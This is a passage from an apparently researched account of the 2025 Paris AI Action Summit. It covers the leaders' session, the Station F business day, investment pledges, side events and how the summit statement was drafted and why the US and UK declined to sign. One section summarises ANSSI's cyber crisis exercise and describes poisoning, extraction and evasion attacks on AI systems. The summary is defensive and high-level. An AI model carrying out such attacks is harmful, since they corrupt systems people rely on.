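Most delegations can only have listened, because the session was too short for every country to give a speech. Vance arrived just before ten, and Macron was back at the Élysée to receive him by 1:08 p.m., so the leaders had at most about three hours. Split equally among the almost 100 countries that France expected, that would have been less than two minutes each, and the main speakers took ten minutes or more.

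This is not unusual for a large summit. Worldcrunch explained that diplomats and experts normally negotiate a final text over several weeks and leave the leaders only the few passages they cannot agree on. In Paris, governments had been holding discussions through the contact groups since the previous summer. The leaders used their morning of speeches to present positions they already held. Macron had told the forum that they would come back to regulation on Tuesday. The speakers did so one after another, but the two who disagreed most about it never discussed it in front of the others.

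The forum had more real discussion, at least on its panels. Government representatives could join them, as Virkkunen was due to do, but the panels were meant to inform an audience and had no authority to settle anything between states.

The French government had expected the forum to lead to many private meetings, and for some guests these were probably the most useful part of the summit. When leaders met, however, AI was often not the main subject. Before the summit, Vance told Breitbart News that he wanted leaders there to help end the war between Russia and Ukraine. Fortune (2025) reported that Ukraine and the Middle East were on the agenda for his lunch with Macron. The White House's *Vice President JD Vance Meets with President Macron of France* (2025) mentions trade, Ukraine and cooperation to improve AI models. Sanger thought the lunch looked like a social occasion, since both men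 had brought their wives.

At about a quarter past three, reporters went into the ambassador's residence to see Vance with von der Leyen and Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. Von der Leyen had sharply criticised American steel tariffs that morning, but she praised the optimism in Vance's AI speech. Vance told the reporters that "we'll have real conversation, so you guys have to leave". The Commission's public recording of the meeting lasts one minute and 22 seconds. The White House's *Vice President JD Vance Meets With European Commission President* lists the subjects as Ukraine, security, trade and energy. It does not mention AI, although Vance had attacked the EU's technology laws a few hours earlier.

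## The business day at Station F and the side events

On Tuesday 11 February, while heads of state and government gave speeches at the Grand Palais, companies and investors met at Station F, on the other side of Paris. Xavier Niel, the founder of the telecoms group Iliad, opened this start-up campus in 2017. According to La French Tech, four organisations ran the business day: Station F, the state investment bank Bpifrance, the start-up association France Digitale, and Numeum, a trade body for digital companies. The government's enterprise directorate supported them, and about a dozen trade associations and ten international partners also took part.

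The organisers invited companies of every size, private investors and public funders. They wanted to show uses of AI that already worked and to arrange meetings that might lead to contracts or investment. Clara Chappaz, the AI minister, had told Maddyness that the best way to support French companies "is by giving them contracts".

### Stages, stands and sales meetings

The main programme ran on two stages. In the "Central Room", the day began at nine with the winners of AI for Efficiency, the government's call for successful uses of AI, which had attracted more than 500 applications. Six round tables followed, on industry, climate, cybersecurity, finance, health and the workplace. La French Tech's *Are you ready for Business Day?* lists 23 companies for these sessions, including large firms such as ArcelorMittal, Crédit Agricole, AstraZeneca and Morgan Stanley as well as French start-ups.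 On the "Master Stage", Julie Huguet, who ran the government's start-up mission, talked with four technology companies about the steps from collecting data to selling a product.

Companies with offices on the campus held their own events. Varza, who runs Station F, announced masterclasses at Google, pitch sessions for ten start-ups at the cloud company OVHcloud, and a talk at the data company Snowflake. Dozens of French firms also had stands. Raphael Frisch, whose company HawAI.Tech makes AI for drones, said in Business France's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* (2025) that the day was a chance to meet partners and that he was pleased by the crowd. Frisch was a client of Business France, the state agency for exports and foreign investment, so his praise is not surprising.

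The heads of the largest American companies were with the political leaders that day. Walt (2025), in *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Sundar Pichai of Google were in the audience for Macron's closing address at the Grand Palais. Walt wrongly includes JD Vance, who had already left, but a press photograph shows Altman with Macron on the Tuesday.

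The speakers at Station F were mostly founders, investors and managers. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which hosts openly released AI models, told entrepreneurs to see themselves as building a global company, not a French one. The investor Antoine Blondeau urged them to consider European stock markets before listing in New York. Both men are French, but Wolf's company has its main headquarters in New York and Blondeau's is in San Francisco, a pattern that worried their hosts.

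Some companies were represented at both the Grand Palais and Station F. Maddyness listed Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, and Rodolphe Saadé, who runs the shipping company CMA CGM, among the guests for the Grand Palais. CMA CGM also had a place on the industry panel at Station F. Another group, of about 40 American and French entrepreneurs and financiers, began Tuesday with an invitation-only breakfast at the National Assembly. They thought European founders lacked the all-consuming ambition of Silicon Valley.

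### How many people came to Station F

France Digitale had expected more than 2,000 people at the business day. Maddyness first reported a forecast of over 3,000 and then, on 10 February, one of over 6,000. The only figure from after the event is Walt's estimate of about 4,000. The business day was only slightly larger than the scientific conference at Palaiseau. The cultural weekend drew 14,000 visitors, although Walt called the business day the biggest event of the week.

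The Business Day team turned applicants away, so a lack of interest does not explain the difference between 6,000 and 4,000. The team told unsuccessful applicants that the event was "a victim of its own success" and had reached its authorised capacity, asked them to stay away, and offered them an online broadcast from nine in the morning to seven in the evening. The highest forecast may have counted people who had registered, or visitors who came for only an hour or two.

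### Macron's visit and the party

Macron came to Station F in the afternoon, after his lunch with Vance. *French tech seeks more investment and easier rules at Paris AI summit* (Rose, 2025) described executives crowding the main hall, hoping to speak with him. One participant told him that he also needed to "bring the entire country on board". Macron had his own reasons to attend, since a survey published in December had found that eight out of ten entrepreneurs no longer trusted him.

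In his speech, Macron defended European regulation but said that companies needed freedom to innovate. He warned that if Europe left AI to leading American and Chinese companies, it might have the best rules in the world and nothing to apply them to. Jules Caron of the French software company Scality agreed about the freedom to innovate, telling Rose that people should create first and regulate afterwards.

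Rudy Lellouche, whose video company Aive had a stand, complained that it was hard to find out what help the state offered start-ups. Customers in the United States also signed contracts much faster, and already made up a fifth of Aive's clients. A business day could at least introduce such a company to more European customers, and on Monday Macron had urged European firms to buy European products.

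OpenAI, Hugging Face and the French start-up H hosted the closing party, with support from the chipmaker AMD and the software company SAP. Guests needed a separate invitation, although Varza published a password for 50 extra places. The party went on late into the night.

### How the investment announcements built up

Chappaz said before the summit that it would be "a great occasion to announce investment projects". Investors and governments made the largest announcements over six days, most of them before the leaders met.

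| Date (February 2025) | Who made the pledge | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | A campus of data centres, site not yet known |
| 7 | Iliad | €3 billion | AI, including €2.5 billion for data centres |
| 7 | Bpifrance | €10 billion by 2029 | French AI companies and the adoption of AI |
| 8 | Brookfield, a Canadian investment firm | €20 billion by 2030 | Data centres, mainly at Cambrai, and related infrastructure |
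| 9 | Macron, on behalf of private investors | €109 billion | Total for France "over the next few years" |
| 10 | EU AI Champions Initiative | €150 billion | AI in Europe |
| 11 | European Commission | €50 billion | The InvestAI programme |

Piquard (2025) traced the French pledges day by day for Le Monde in *IA : avec l'annonce de « 109 milliards d'euros d'investissements » privés*. The first came on the Thursday, when Macron and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, signed an agreement in Paris that included an AI campus. Fortune's *UAE to invest billions of euros in France* (2025) put the campus's planned capacity at up to a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. On the same day, a committee of French ministers, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, published its AI strategy, *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025). The strategy put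 French spending on AI research and technology since 2018 at over €2.5 billion, a small fraction of what private investors were now promising.

Macron gave the total on television on Sunday evening, just before the forum opened. The European companies made their pledge on Monday, and the Commission added its own money on Tuesday, bringing the European total to €200 billion, according to CSIS. *The Paris Summit*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, gives slightly different figures, with 70 companies in the alliance and €58 billion of public money.

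### What was in the €109 billion

Macron told the forum on Monday that the summit had "confirmed" €109 billion of private investment, foreign and French. Most of it was for data centres. But a list by Stargardter of Reuters shows that some of the commitments were much firmer than others.

Some of the money was not new. Amazon's contribution included €1.2 billion that it had pledged the previous May at Choose France, the annual event where Macron courts foreign investors. Iliad's €3 billion was also for plans already under way, according to *Iliad to spend €3 billion on AI* (Lennighan, 2025).

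Other amounts were upper limits or preliminary. The data-centre company Digital Realty promised a total that "could reach" €6 billion. The British cloud company Fluidstack had signed only a memorandum of understanding with the French government for a supercomputer whose first phase would cost €10 billion. The American investment firm Apollo was offering $5 billion for energy projects related to AI. Mistral expected to spend several billion euros on a data centre south of Paris but gave no exact figure.

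The Emirati pledge matters most for the total. Business France listed it at €50 billion, the top of the range. With that figure, the amounts that Reuters and Business France give for individual investors add up to between €96 billion and €100 billion, depending on how much of Amazon's longer-term plan is counted. Mistral and some smaller investors could account for the rest. With the lower figure of €30 billion, the same list comes to about €80 billion or less. Macron's total therefore probably assumed that the Emirates would spend the full €50 billion, although nobody had yet named a site.

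In an interview quoted in Daily Sabah's *Macron unveils ambitious $112 billion AI investment plan for France*, Macron called the sum "exactly the equivalent for France" of Stargate, the $500 billion data-centre project that Donald Trump had announced in January. The comparison works by population, since the United States has about five times as many people as France. The US economy is about nine times as large, so relative to GDP the French figure is even larger than Macron suggested. The technology newsletter cafetech, in *Des milliards pour l'IA... et rien d'autre*, objected that Stargate was a single project led by OpenAI and SoftBank, whereas the Élysée had added up separate announcements to reach a big number. That is a fair description of the French total, although Stargate too was still mostly a promise.

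The pledges were also hard to reconcile with the summit's theme of sustainable AI. Macron responded by pointing to France's spare nuclear electricity, which he also advertised at the forum. Piquard noted that local shortages were still possible. Marseille had considered a moratorium on new data centres because of the strain on its grid, and campaigners warned that AI could compete for electricity with cars and factories.

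Two of the largest investors, Brookfield and MGX (the Emirati fund behind the campus), also appear in a later official total. Choose France's *9e édition du Sommet* (2026) names them among the investors in 71 projects worth €93 billion, so they were still interested in France 16 months later. Given how Amazon's pledge was treated, however, the €93 billion can't simply be added to the €109 billion.

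### A hundred side events

The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs expected more than 100 events around the summit on 11 February alone, including the business day. Laura Caroli of CSIS later counted around 100 over about ten days, some of them independent of the government. If her count is right, there must have been far fewer events on 11 February than the ministry expected.

An OECD list of events runs from 6 to 12 February and covers education, data protection, disinformation, the management of workers by software, and AI's use of energy and water. Of the 13 events besides the summit, the OECD marked three as invitation-only. Industry also held a large conference on 7 February, the second of the science days, for which Numeum's *AI France Summit 2025* (2024) claims more than 1,000 participants.

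| Type | Example | Date and place | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministerial meeting | Global Partnership on AI | 9 February, Paris | Ministers |
| Closed discussion | AI in Africa | 10 February, Grand Palais | Invited guests |
| Congress | Public AI Congress | 11 February, École Normale Supérieure | People approved by the organisers |
| Military talks | AI in defence | 10 February, École Militaire | Armed forces, diplomats, defence companies, researchers |
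| Crisis exercise | Cyberattack on AI systems | 11 February, Campus Cyber | AI and cybersecurity professionals |
| Safety conference | International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | 6–7 February, OECD headquarters | Free attendance and livestream |
| Safety meeting | AI Safety Connect | 9 February, Paris | Invited guests |

### Ministers, African governments and public AI

Of the side events, the ministerial meeting of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) on 9 February most resembled a summit. GPAI is an international body that combined its work with the OECD's in July 2024 and has 44 members, according to its published minutes (GPAI, 2025). France hosted the meeting with Serbia and Slovakia, and more than 50 ministers attended, according to Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers*. Macron, Justin Trudeau and Mathias Cormann, the OECD's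 secretary-general, presented the conclusions.

Unlike the summits, GPAI has a permanent organisation. The OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* explains that GPAI's council includes ministers and representatives of business, civil society, trade unions and technical experts. The council met again alongside the New Delhi summit in February 2026, so governments could continue their discussions in the council whatever each new host put on the main programme.

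The closed discussion on Africa at the Grand Palais continued one that the Paris Peace Forum had held in November. *The Forum's Program* (2025) lists the subjects as infrastructure, governance, innovation and possible partnerships. The Forum does not record any decision. On the Tuesday it also helped to organise a closed meeting of African digital ministers from Smart Africa, a network of 40 countries. The summit week gave these governments a chance to meet possible funders and one another. Privacy probably made such talks easier, but it also makes their results hard to judge.

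The organisers of the Public AI Congress, who included the British think tank Chatham House and a European branch of the Internet Archive, wanted governments and non-profits to build AI infrastructure for the common good. The Public AI Network's *Public AI Congress* (2025) lists short talks by people already doing this at public institutions, including AI Sweden and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, followed by a round table on shared problems. The congress lasted an hour and a half. The word "public" in its name referred to the kind of AI, not to open admission, and people had to apply before they learned the location.

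### Soldiers and a simulated cyberattack

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces held its talks at the École Militaire on the Monday afternoon, at the same time as the forum. Speakers were to discuss AI on the battlefield, international law, the risks of military AI, and models that need little computing power or electricity and so might run on a drone or a vehicle. French defence companies had stands beside the two lecture halls. Numalis, a French company that took part in the summit, quotes Sébastien Lecornu, the armed forces minister, as saying that France was "taking the lead in military AI".

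The best documented side event is the cyber crisis exercise, because its organiser published the method as well as the results. France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, ran it with Campus Cyber, a cybersecurity industry centre. The agency thought that AI and security specialists were not working together enough, so it put them in the same room and gave them two scenarios in which attackers had compromised an AI system's supply chain. The supply chain is the data, models and software that the system's owner gets from outside.

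ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports that more than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, representing 70 companies, with another 50 people as facilitators and observers. The two groups together account for the figure of nearly 250 in the agency's press release of 12 February, just below the 250 to 300 the French government had planned for.

The press release describes three kinds of attack specific to AI. In poisoning, an attacker alters the training data or the model, for example so that a surveillance system ignores anyone in clothes of a certain colour. In extraction, the attacker recovers confidential information from a model, such as the formula of a vaccine. In evasion, the attacker leaves the system intact and disguises the input, perhaps by changing the details of a bank transfer so that the software does not recognise a fraud. ANSSI nevertheless considered ordinary cyberattacks,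 such as the theft of administrator accounts, the more credible threat to AI systems for now.

Participants worked through 11 questions and agreed on several weaknesses. Organisations shared too little information about flaws in AI models, and suppliers and customers did not always know who was responsible when something went wrong. Specialists also struggled to tell why a model had made a mistake. Participants recommended testing a limited version of a system before releasing it widely, and writing security alerts that data scientists could understand. The recommendations are not binding, but ANSSI published a kit in English so that other organisations could repeat the exercise.

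The Paris Peace Forum held a smaller meeting on similar problems the same day. It released a report, *Charting the International Governance of the AI-Cyber Nexus* (2025), with a method for deciding when AI needs new security rules and when governments can adapt existing ones.

### The independent safety conferences

Several meetings addressed the dangers of advanced AI, most of them before the summit opened. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, a non-profit founded in 2024, held its first conference on 6 and 7 February at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at Berkeley, was the association's president.

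The conference had more than 40 talks, on subjects from disinformation to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Geoffrey Hinton spoke about what it means for a machine to understand something. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield wanted lawmakers to prepare for AI's effects. The participants also included Anca Dragan, who led AI safety at Google DeepMind, and critics of present-day AI such as Kate Crawford and Margaret Mitchell, so the conference covered more than distant catastrophes.

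The conference was independent of the French government, but officials took part. Cormann was on the list of speakers, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, attended. At the end, the association issued a ten-point call to action for binding safety standards, international cooperation and more public money for research. The conference's weakness was its date, which clashed with the science days at Palaiseau. The OECD and the UK AI Safety Institute planned a session there for the Friday morning on risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer should take extra precautions. The OECD also scheduled the launch that morning of a system for companies to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI.

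AI Safety Connect took place on Sunday 9 February, from early afternoon until 10:30 p.m. According to ITEdgeNews (2025), the participants included Russell, Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, the investor Jaan Tallinn and two Chinese experts, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng. Zeng had chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. The OECD's programme listed panels on international cooperation, safety at the leading AI companies and coordination among the national AI safety institutes.

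The main launch there was Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness (GRASP), an online catalogue that matches more than 80 types of AI risk with over 200 tools or methods for reducing them. The Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai led the project, with help from researchers in France and Beijing and support from the Future of Life Institute. GRASP was part of a GPAI programme, and the OECD was to publish it on its website. This gave it a route to the governments meeting elsewhere in Paris that day, although Macron's programme did not feature it prominently. Officials without technical staff could find the catalogue useful.

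On the same Sunday, experts on AI security met separately. FAR.AI's *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025) lists talks on protecting powerful models from attackers, including one about the UK AI Safety Institute's test environments for hacking. AI Safety Connect continued after the summit with a meeting during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. In Electronics Media's *AI Safety Connect advances the discussion around AI risks* (2025), it described the meeting as a step towards treating AI safety as urgently as nuclear security.

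Discussions of safety were easy to find in Paris, though mostly away from the main stages. Some companies had promised at the Seoul summit to publish their safety frameworks in time for the French one. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, writing for RUSI, complained that the programme included no follow-up to this promise. Caroli found that many of the companies had kept it, but that none presented its framework at the summit. They used their time there to show new products.

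### Did industry attend a separate summit?

The programme at Station F supports Caroli's impression that business and everyone else were attending separate summits. All 23 participants that La French Tech named for the six round tables were companies. Even the session on the workplace had four businesses, including the freelance marketplace Malt and the delivery company Wolt, and no trade union, although the summit's working group on jobs had included unions for months.

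The schedule made the separation worse, because the side events with the summit's logo took place on the business day, when the leaders' session was also held. The Public AI Congress, for example, overlapped with the cybersecurity panel at Station F.

Attendance at the side events was more mixed. Seventy companies sent people to ANSSI's exercise, and Google DeepMind's head of safety attended the conference at the OECD. Some people also went to several parts of the programme. McDermid, for example, followed five days of events, from the science days to a panel at the Grand Palais. Numeum (2025) announced that its president, Véronique Torner, would speak at Station F the day after representing French technology companies at the Grand Palais.

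Caroli's description therefore fits the business day better than the week as a whole. Company researchers and security staff went to meetings about risk, where they met academics and officials. There is much less evidence that people from outside industry went to the business day, and campaigners or union representatives who wanted to question the investors at Station F would have needed a separate invitation.

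## How the summit statement was negotiated

On 11 February, the Élysée published the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which has six paragraphs and about 800 words. Officials had settled almost all the wording by 30 January, so the leaders mainly had to decide whether to sign.

### The drafters and the governments they consulted

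Anne Bouverot's team probably drafted the statement, since France's note to EU ministers of 26 November 2024 put her, as Macron's envoy, in charge of the preparations. Neither the French government's plans nor the EU's papers on the summit name a drafter. India appears as co-chair at the top of every known version, but it is unclear how much of the text Indian officials wrote.

A joint statement was not prominent in the French plans at first. In the November note, the French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs named three main results it hoped for: a global platform to help countries build up their AI abilities, more sustainable AI, and clearer global governance. The ministry did not mention a declaration. But the European Commission already expected one, and had told the member states a week earlier that it intended to endorse the summit's statements.

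The consultation inside the EU is the best documented. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the dates. On 2 December the member states authorised the Commission to negotiate. The Commission presented drafts to national officials on 14, 21 and 31 January and invited written comments. The Austrian Parliament's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) records that Austria sent comments on 31 January. On 4 February the Commission submitted a final version, revised in response to the feedback.

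The EU member states' ambassadors agreed on 5 February to let governments vote on the statement by email. In the Council of the European Union's *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its secretariat asked for a yes or no by noon the next day. It extended the deadline twice without giving a reason, but the vote finished before the final deadline. The Council's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) reports that it ended at 7.09 p.m. on 6 February, with every government in favour.

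All 27 EU members, almost half of the countries that eventually signed, had approved the statement four days before the forum opened, so they could hardly have been negotiating it at the leaders' session.

Much less is known about the role of governments outside the EU. A draft circulated on 30 January, according to a Reuters report in Business Recorder, which does not name the recipients. The British Prime Minister's office said it had worked with the French. An official from a signatory country told the Financial Times about being present for talks on the text, so at least some governments discussed it with one another, but the report gives no date or place for those talks. Nor do these accounts show whether African or Asian governments saw the early drafts or could change the text.

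EU officials were discussing a draft of the statement on 14 January, six days before Donald Trump took office. Any American contribution up to that point came from the Biden administration, whose AI policy Trump then abandoned.

### The leak, and what changed afterwards

In the week before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* published the full 30 January draft of the statement, which several sources had supplied. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the UK AI Safety Institute, told the newsletter that the draft "says effectively nothing except for platitudes". He thought that signing such a text would not be in the Trump administration's interests, and that Britain should strongly consider doing the same if the United States refused. Nick Moës of The Future Society, which had helped to run the public consultation, called the plan to monitor AI's energy use an important step forward, but wanted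 stronger international efforts against systemic risks.

Transformer did not expect substantial revisions, and there were none. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is the version sent to EU governments on 7 February, and it allows a comparison of three stages of the text.

| Passage | Leaked draft, 30 January | EU version, 7 February | Published text, 11 February |
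|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries taking part | "XX" | "XX" | "over 100" |
| Limit to civil uses of AI | None in Transformer's copy | In a footnote | In a footnote |
| Founders of the public-interest AI platform | Unnamed | Unnamed | Nine countries, in a footnote |
| Other work on AI governance | Signatories "take notes" of discussions in international forums | Signatories "have worked towards a mapping" of the field | Same as 30 January |
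| Dialogue on governance | No footnote | No footnote | Footnote on the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process |

Most of these changes filled in blanks or added footnotes. The published text kept even small mistakes, such as "though the creation of network of Observatories", where the drafters must have meant "through". The passage on competition is also missing a comma, so market concentration appears to be "driving industrial recovery and development". If many governments had gone through the wording line by line after 30 January, somebody would probably have corrected these errors.

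The mapping mentioned in the sentence on governance probably referred to the work of the summit's contact group on governance, which wanted to draw up a "cartography" of the fields in which AI needs governance. The group's Indian and French co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, wrote in *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* that its 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society organisations had met for seven months.

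The sentence about this work is missing from the leaked draft, appears in the EU version and is missing again from the published text. Perhaps the drafters added it to test support, and some governments did not want to endorse a map that only 29 states had worked on. None of the three versions comes with an explanation. The EU governments had approved a slightly different text from the one published on 11 February, but the difference is too small to matter much.

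### What the signatories agreed

The first two paragraphs of the statement are about general aims. The signatories want AI to serve the public interest, and they want to help developing countries to build their own capacity. The third paragraph refers to existing work by bodies such as the UN, the OECD and the African Union, and then sets six priorities:

- making AI accessible, to narrow the gap between people and countries with good digital technology and those without
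- ensuring that AI is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- helping innovation to thrive while avoiding market concentration
- using AI in ways that are good for work and growth
- making AI sustainable for people and the planet
- strengthening international cooperation on governance

The statement then lists three items for delivering on these priorities. The first is the Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator, which its founding members had launched to support shared data, models, training and computing power. In the second, the signatories welcome an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. In the third, they recognise a need for better knowledge about AI's effect on jobs, which a network of observatories is to provide.

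The fourth paragraph is about global governance. Its firmest promise is to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both under the UN. Governments had already promised both in the UN's Global Digital Compact, so in Paris they only reaffirmed them. The fifth paragraph covers trust and safety, and the last mentions later AI meetings, including ones in Kigali and Thailand.

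The statement contains no budget or deadline, and no signatory has to join the platform or pay for an observatory. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was hard to see exactly what the British government disagreed with.

### The safety passage in Paris and at Bletchley

In the statement's fifth paragraph, the signatories commend the summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul and note the voluntary commitments made there. They promise to continue work on transparency and to keep addressing "the risks of AI to information integrity", roughly the danger that people can no longer trust what they read and see. This is the only specific risk in the paragraph.

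The Bletchley Declaration was much more precise than the Paris statement. It distinguished deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. A researcher or official could work out from it what to test for, which is hardly possible with the Paris text.

Neither the Paris statement nor the Bletchley Declaration was binding, so the Paris signatories gave up no legal protection. The Paris text is fairly concrete on energy because it names the agency that would help collect the data. But the governments did not use the International AI Safety Report to make the safety passage equally specific.

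### The promises from Seoul

Some of the voluntary commitments that the signatories "note" were due by the Paris summit. On 21 May 2024, 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the companies came from the United States, China, the Middle East and Europe, among other places. Leading developers that had not yet published a safety framework, a document explaining how they would measure the risks of their most capable models, were to do so before the Paris summit.

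The terms were quite strict for a voluntary agreement. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, each company had to describe the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable and the steps it would take to stay below them. If it could not keep the risk below a threshold, it would not develop or release the model.

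More organisations joined later. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* gives a total of 20. The UK government added more names to its own list on 7 February 2025, three days before the forum.

Caroli found that many of the companies kept their promise. METR, a research group that tests advanced models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which includes policies from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The list also includes smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic, as well as Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The deadline seems to have had some effect, although a few of the companies already had a policy before Seoul.

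The published programmes listed no official session for reviewing these documents. The closest was the panel on trust and industry commitments at the Grand Palais on 10 February. The companies had promised to publish their frameworks but not to defend them in front of governments, so they did not break their word by presenting none of them at the summit. Officials could still have compared the documents with the Seoul terms fairly easily, for instance by checking whether each company had set a threshold and said what it would do if it was reached.

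In Seoul, the governments had also agreed to identify the thresholds at which the risks from frontier models would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. They did worse on this than the companies because, as Transformer pointed out, the Paris statement contains neither the thresholds nor a plan for developing them later.

### What was still open on 10 and 11 February

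By the time the forum opened, the main uncertainty was who would sign the statement. On Tuesday morning, as the leaders gathered, Reuters reported that American support was still in question. International Intrigue, a newsletter with a reporter in Paris, wrote in *Paris AI Summit hangs in the balance* that Macron's team was playing down the statement's importance. This suggests that the hosts already expected at least one refusal.

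Keir Starmer, the British Prime Minister, stayed at home and sent the technology secretary. The newsletter also passed on an unconfirmed rumour that he stayed away because the leaked draft had exposed the disagreement between the Americans and the Europeans.

Later that day, The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit* reported that Downing Street would not comment on "live" discussions in Paris. The text had hardly changed since 30 January, so these discussions were probably about who would sign it.

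The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025) reports that both refusals were confirmed soon after Vance's speech on Tuesday morning. Other governments therefore knew by around midday, and the American doubts had been in the news by that morning at the latest. None of these reports shows when Washington and London told the French or Indian hosts.

### Why the United States refused

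The United States gave no official reason for not signing the statement, Agence Europe noted. Vance's speech came closest to an explanation, and DW, the German broadcaster, found the British "less forthcoming" by comparison. But Vance mainly attacked excessive regulation, and the statement does not call for any new laws, so his speech explains the administration's general attitude better than its objection to this text.

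Unnamed sources gave more specific reasons. Politico, as summarised by heise, attributed the refusal to the passages on sustainable and inclusive AI. In the Financial Times report, reposted as Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, the official who had been present for the talks said the Americans were put off by language about multilateralism, meaning cooperation among many states through common institutions. The statement does list coordinating international governance as one of its six priorities.

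These explanations are compatible, and Caroli reported both. The words in question were all in the draft of 30 January, so the hosts had time to change them. But "inclusive" and "sustainable" were in the title, and international governance was one of France's three main aims for the summit. Removing all of this would have left France and India with a very different statement. It is not known whether the Americans ever proposed another wording.

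### Why the United Kingdom refused

On Tuesday, the British Prime Minister's spokesperson at first said only that Britain would sign nothing that was not in its national interest. In the afternoon, LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) carried a longer statement. The government felt that the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. The government agreed with much of the rest of the declaration, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

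Britain's complaint that the statement did not go far enough is partly fair. The passage on governance is vague, and the footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, which excludes military questions. But the same footnote describes this limit as the approach of the earlier summits, whose main texts Britain had signed and helped to write. A person close to the British government also told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive", which is hard to reconcile with the complaint.

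Many people suspected that Britain was following the United States. Downing Street denied it, and its spokesperson claimed not to be aware of the American position, which is hard to believe given that day's press coverage. Heise mentioned reports that London saw little sense in a joint declaration without the leading AI nation. A Labour MP told The Guardian that Britain had little choice but to be "downstream" of the United States, and feared that American companies might stop giving the UK AI Safety Institute access to their latest models. Britain's security concerns may well have been sincere, but they do not fully explain why it refused such a mild text. A wish to avoid opposing Washington probably played a part.

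Opinion in Britain was divided. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact said the refusal to sign risked damaging the country's credibility on safe AI. Tim Flagg, who runs the trade body UKAI, cautiously welcomed the decision. He hoped Britain would keep working closely with the United States, and questioned how to balance environmental responsibility with the industry's need for more energy.

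### How many signed

The number of signatories depends on the date of the count, because the Élysée said on Tuesday 11 February that more countries might sign in the hours after the summit. Its press text from that day has 58 country entries, but Estonia appears twice, so the total is 57. The text also lists 15 organisations, including the UN, the OECD, the research institute Inria, the campaign group Center for Democracy and Technology, and the company Hugging Face. Nobody outside government had been able to sign the Bletchley Declaration.

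The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada adds Cambodia, for a total of 58 countries plus the European Union and the African Union Commission. These 60 entries are probably the source of the "60 countries" in many news reports. On 13 February, Climate Action's *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI* (2025) gave 61 countries in addition to the two unions. Caroli also gives 61, but includes regional blocs. The Canadian figure of 58 is the safest because the list names every country.

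More than 40 of the countries with participants at the summit are therefore missing from the list, although some may not have sent a government delegation. The Philippines, which had supported the Bletchley Declaration, is not on it.

### Projects for willing partners

Alongside the statement, France and its partners launched projects that needed agreement only from those taking part. Britain refused the statement but joined the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI on the same day. It also backed a separate statement on cybersecurity. The French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reports that the coalition had 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, ten countries and five international organisations. France led the coalition with the UN Environment Programme and the ITU.

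One of the summit's contact groups began working on public-interest AI in June 2024, and in November France told EU ministers that it wanted to launch a global platform for it. Before the summit, Politico obtained slides about an "AI Foundation" that governments, companies and philanthropies would fund. The plans included work on linguistic diversity, tools for trust and safety, and a trust through which media outlets could negotiate jointly with AI companies.

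The draft of 30 January described the platform as already "launched" by its founding members but did not yet name any of them. When Italy approved the statement on 6 February, it reserved the right to decide later whether to join the platform, because too few details were available. It could do so without delaying the statement or the platform.

By 11 February nine countries had agreed to be founders of the project: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. It started that day as a foundation called Current AI, with an initial $400 million. Italy signed the statement but was not among the founders.

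## Whether the open format made the negotiation shallower

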